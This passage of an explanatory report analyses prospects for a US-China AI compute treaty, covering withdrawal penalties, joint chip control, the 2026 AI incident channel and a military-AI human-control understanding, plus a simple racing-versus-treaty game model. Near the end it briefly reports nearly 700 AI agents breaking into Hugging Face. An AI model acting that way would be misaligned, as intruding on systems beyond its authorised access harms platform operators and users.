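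The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, wants much stricter rules for withdrawal. A country that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping other members neutralise its large chip clusters. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware.

These rules might deter a small country that depends on imported chips. They are much less credible against the United States or China, since an attack on either country's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. A state that left the agreement to use its chips would also have little reason to help neutralise them. The MIRI team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents, but North Korea shows that even a poor and isolated country can withstand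 severe pressure.

Some researchers want members to hold the keys to one another's chips, so that none could start a forbidden training run alone. This would give other members some power over a state that left. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this joint control as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. It also predicts that many countries would reject any system that lets foreigners switch off their computers.

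### What the two governments had agreed by November 2026

The United States and China held talks on AI in the autumn of 2026, but public accounts mention no limit on compute. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September. Their governments then agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to keep meeting, and UDN reports that they scheduled the next round for 27 November. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, says the dialogue will cover AI's risks and benefits.

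Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government might not know about an incident it needed to warn the other about. A treaty on compute would face the same difficulty, since it would also depend on reliable domestic reporting.

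President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

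The agreement is still vague. VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because inspectors can count the chips in a military data centre but can't easily tell whether an officer really considered a decision or just approved what the AI recommended.

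Trump has opposed slowing AI down. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not permit it. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

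China's position is less clear, because the claim that it opposes slowing down comes from Trump. Xi has been more cautious in public, calling in Shenzhen for closer communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report that quotes Xinhua. But he did not propose a limit on compute, and China is still trying to expand its chip industry. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building up its own supply.

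### Would the leader agree?

People who think a treaty is possible usually argue from the danger of racing. Finke compares AI with nuclear weapons in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war, and governments that feared such a war later accepted international inspections they might otherwise have rejected. If American and Chinese leaders saw AI as a comparable danger, each might accept burdensome limits to stop the other from racing ahead. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they would favour slower development, though they doubted an international agreement was feasible.

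A common objection is that cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones overtook them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a treaty could work without every country, provided its members controlled the supply of advanced chips. Members could withhold chips from outsiders, ban imports of their AI services, and offer supervised access to compute to any country that joined. This answers the worry about smaller countries well, but it assumes that the United States and China have both joined, and many sceptics doubt that whichever is ahead in AI would do so.

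The sceptics can point to how little the United States and China have agreed so far. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit may have achieved about as much as the present relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On that view, the United States has a lead to protect and China has little reason to settle for second place.

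A simple model shows when both countries could prefer a treaty. Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a country, while losing it or suffering an AI catastrophe is worth 0. If a country has probability *w* of winning a race that avoids catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is *c*, racing is worth

*w* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose also that a treaty avoids the catastrophe and divides a total value of 1 between the two countries. A treaty can satisfy both countries only if the values they place on racing add up to less than 1.

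| What the two governments believe | Value of racing to the United States | Value of racing to China | Could a treaty satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the US an 80% chance of winning, and catastrophe 10% | 0.72 | 0.18 | Yes |
| The US gives itself 80%, China gives itself 40%, and both give catastrophe 10% | 0.72 | 0.36 | No |
| The US gives itself 80%, China gives itself 40%, and both give catastrophe 30% | 0.56 | 0.28 | Yes |

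In the first case, the United States would reject a treaty that gave each country 0.5 but accept one that gave it 0.75 and China 0.25. The leader therefore has a reason to accept limits that preserve enough of its lead, and the weaker country has a reason to settle for less, as Japan did in 1922.

In the second case, which is closer to McGuire's description, each country is so optimistic about the race that no division of the benefits can satisfy both. In the third case, the countries are still optimistic, but their fear of catastrophe outweighs their optimism. Poor verification would make agreement harder in every case, because each country would value the treaty less if it thought the other might cheat.

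The model leaves out domestic politics, which may make a compute treaty harder to sign than the naval treaty was. Giving up battleships saved governments money, but private companies pay for most AI chips and expect to profit from them. Those companies would lobby against a limit, and a government that accepted one would give up tax revenue and economic growth.

On present evidence, the sceptics seem right about the near future. The American government wants to keep its lead, and Trump describes AI as "almost completely good". The incidents of 2026 have not changed this. When nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the two governments responded by planning a way to warn each other, not by limiting compute.

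This could change if a much worse incident convinced both governments that racing was too dangerous, or if China caught up and the United States no longer expected to win. Finke expects beliefs about the risks to converge as the risks become more apparent. But a frightened United States would probably prefer a common ceiling on training to a cap on its share of the world's compute. A ceiling would reduce the danger from more powerful models while letting the United States keep its lead in chips.
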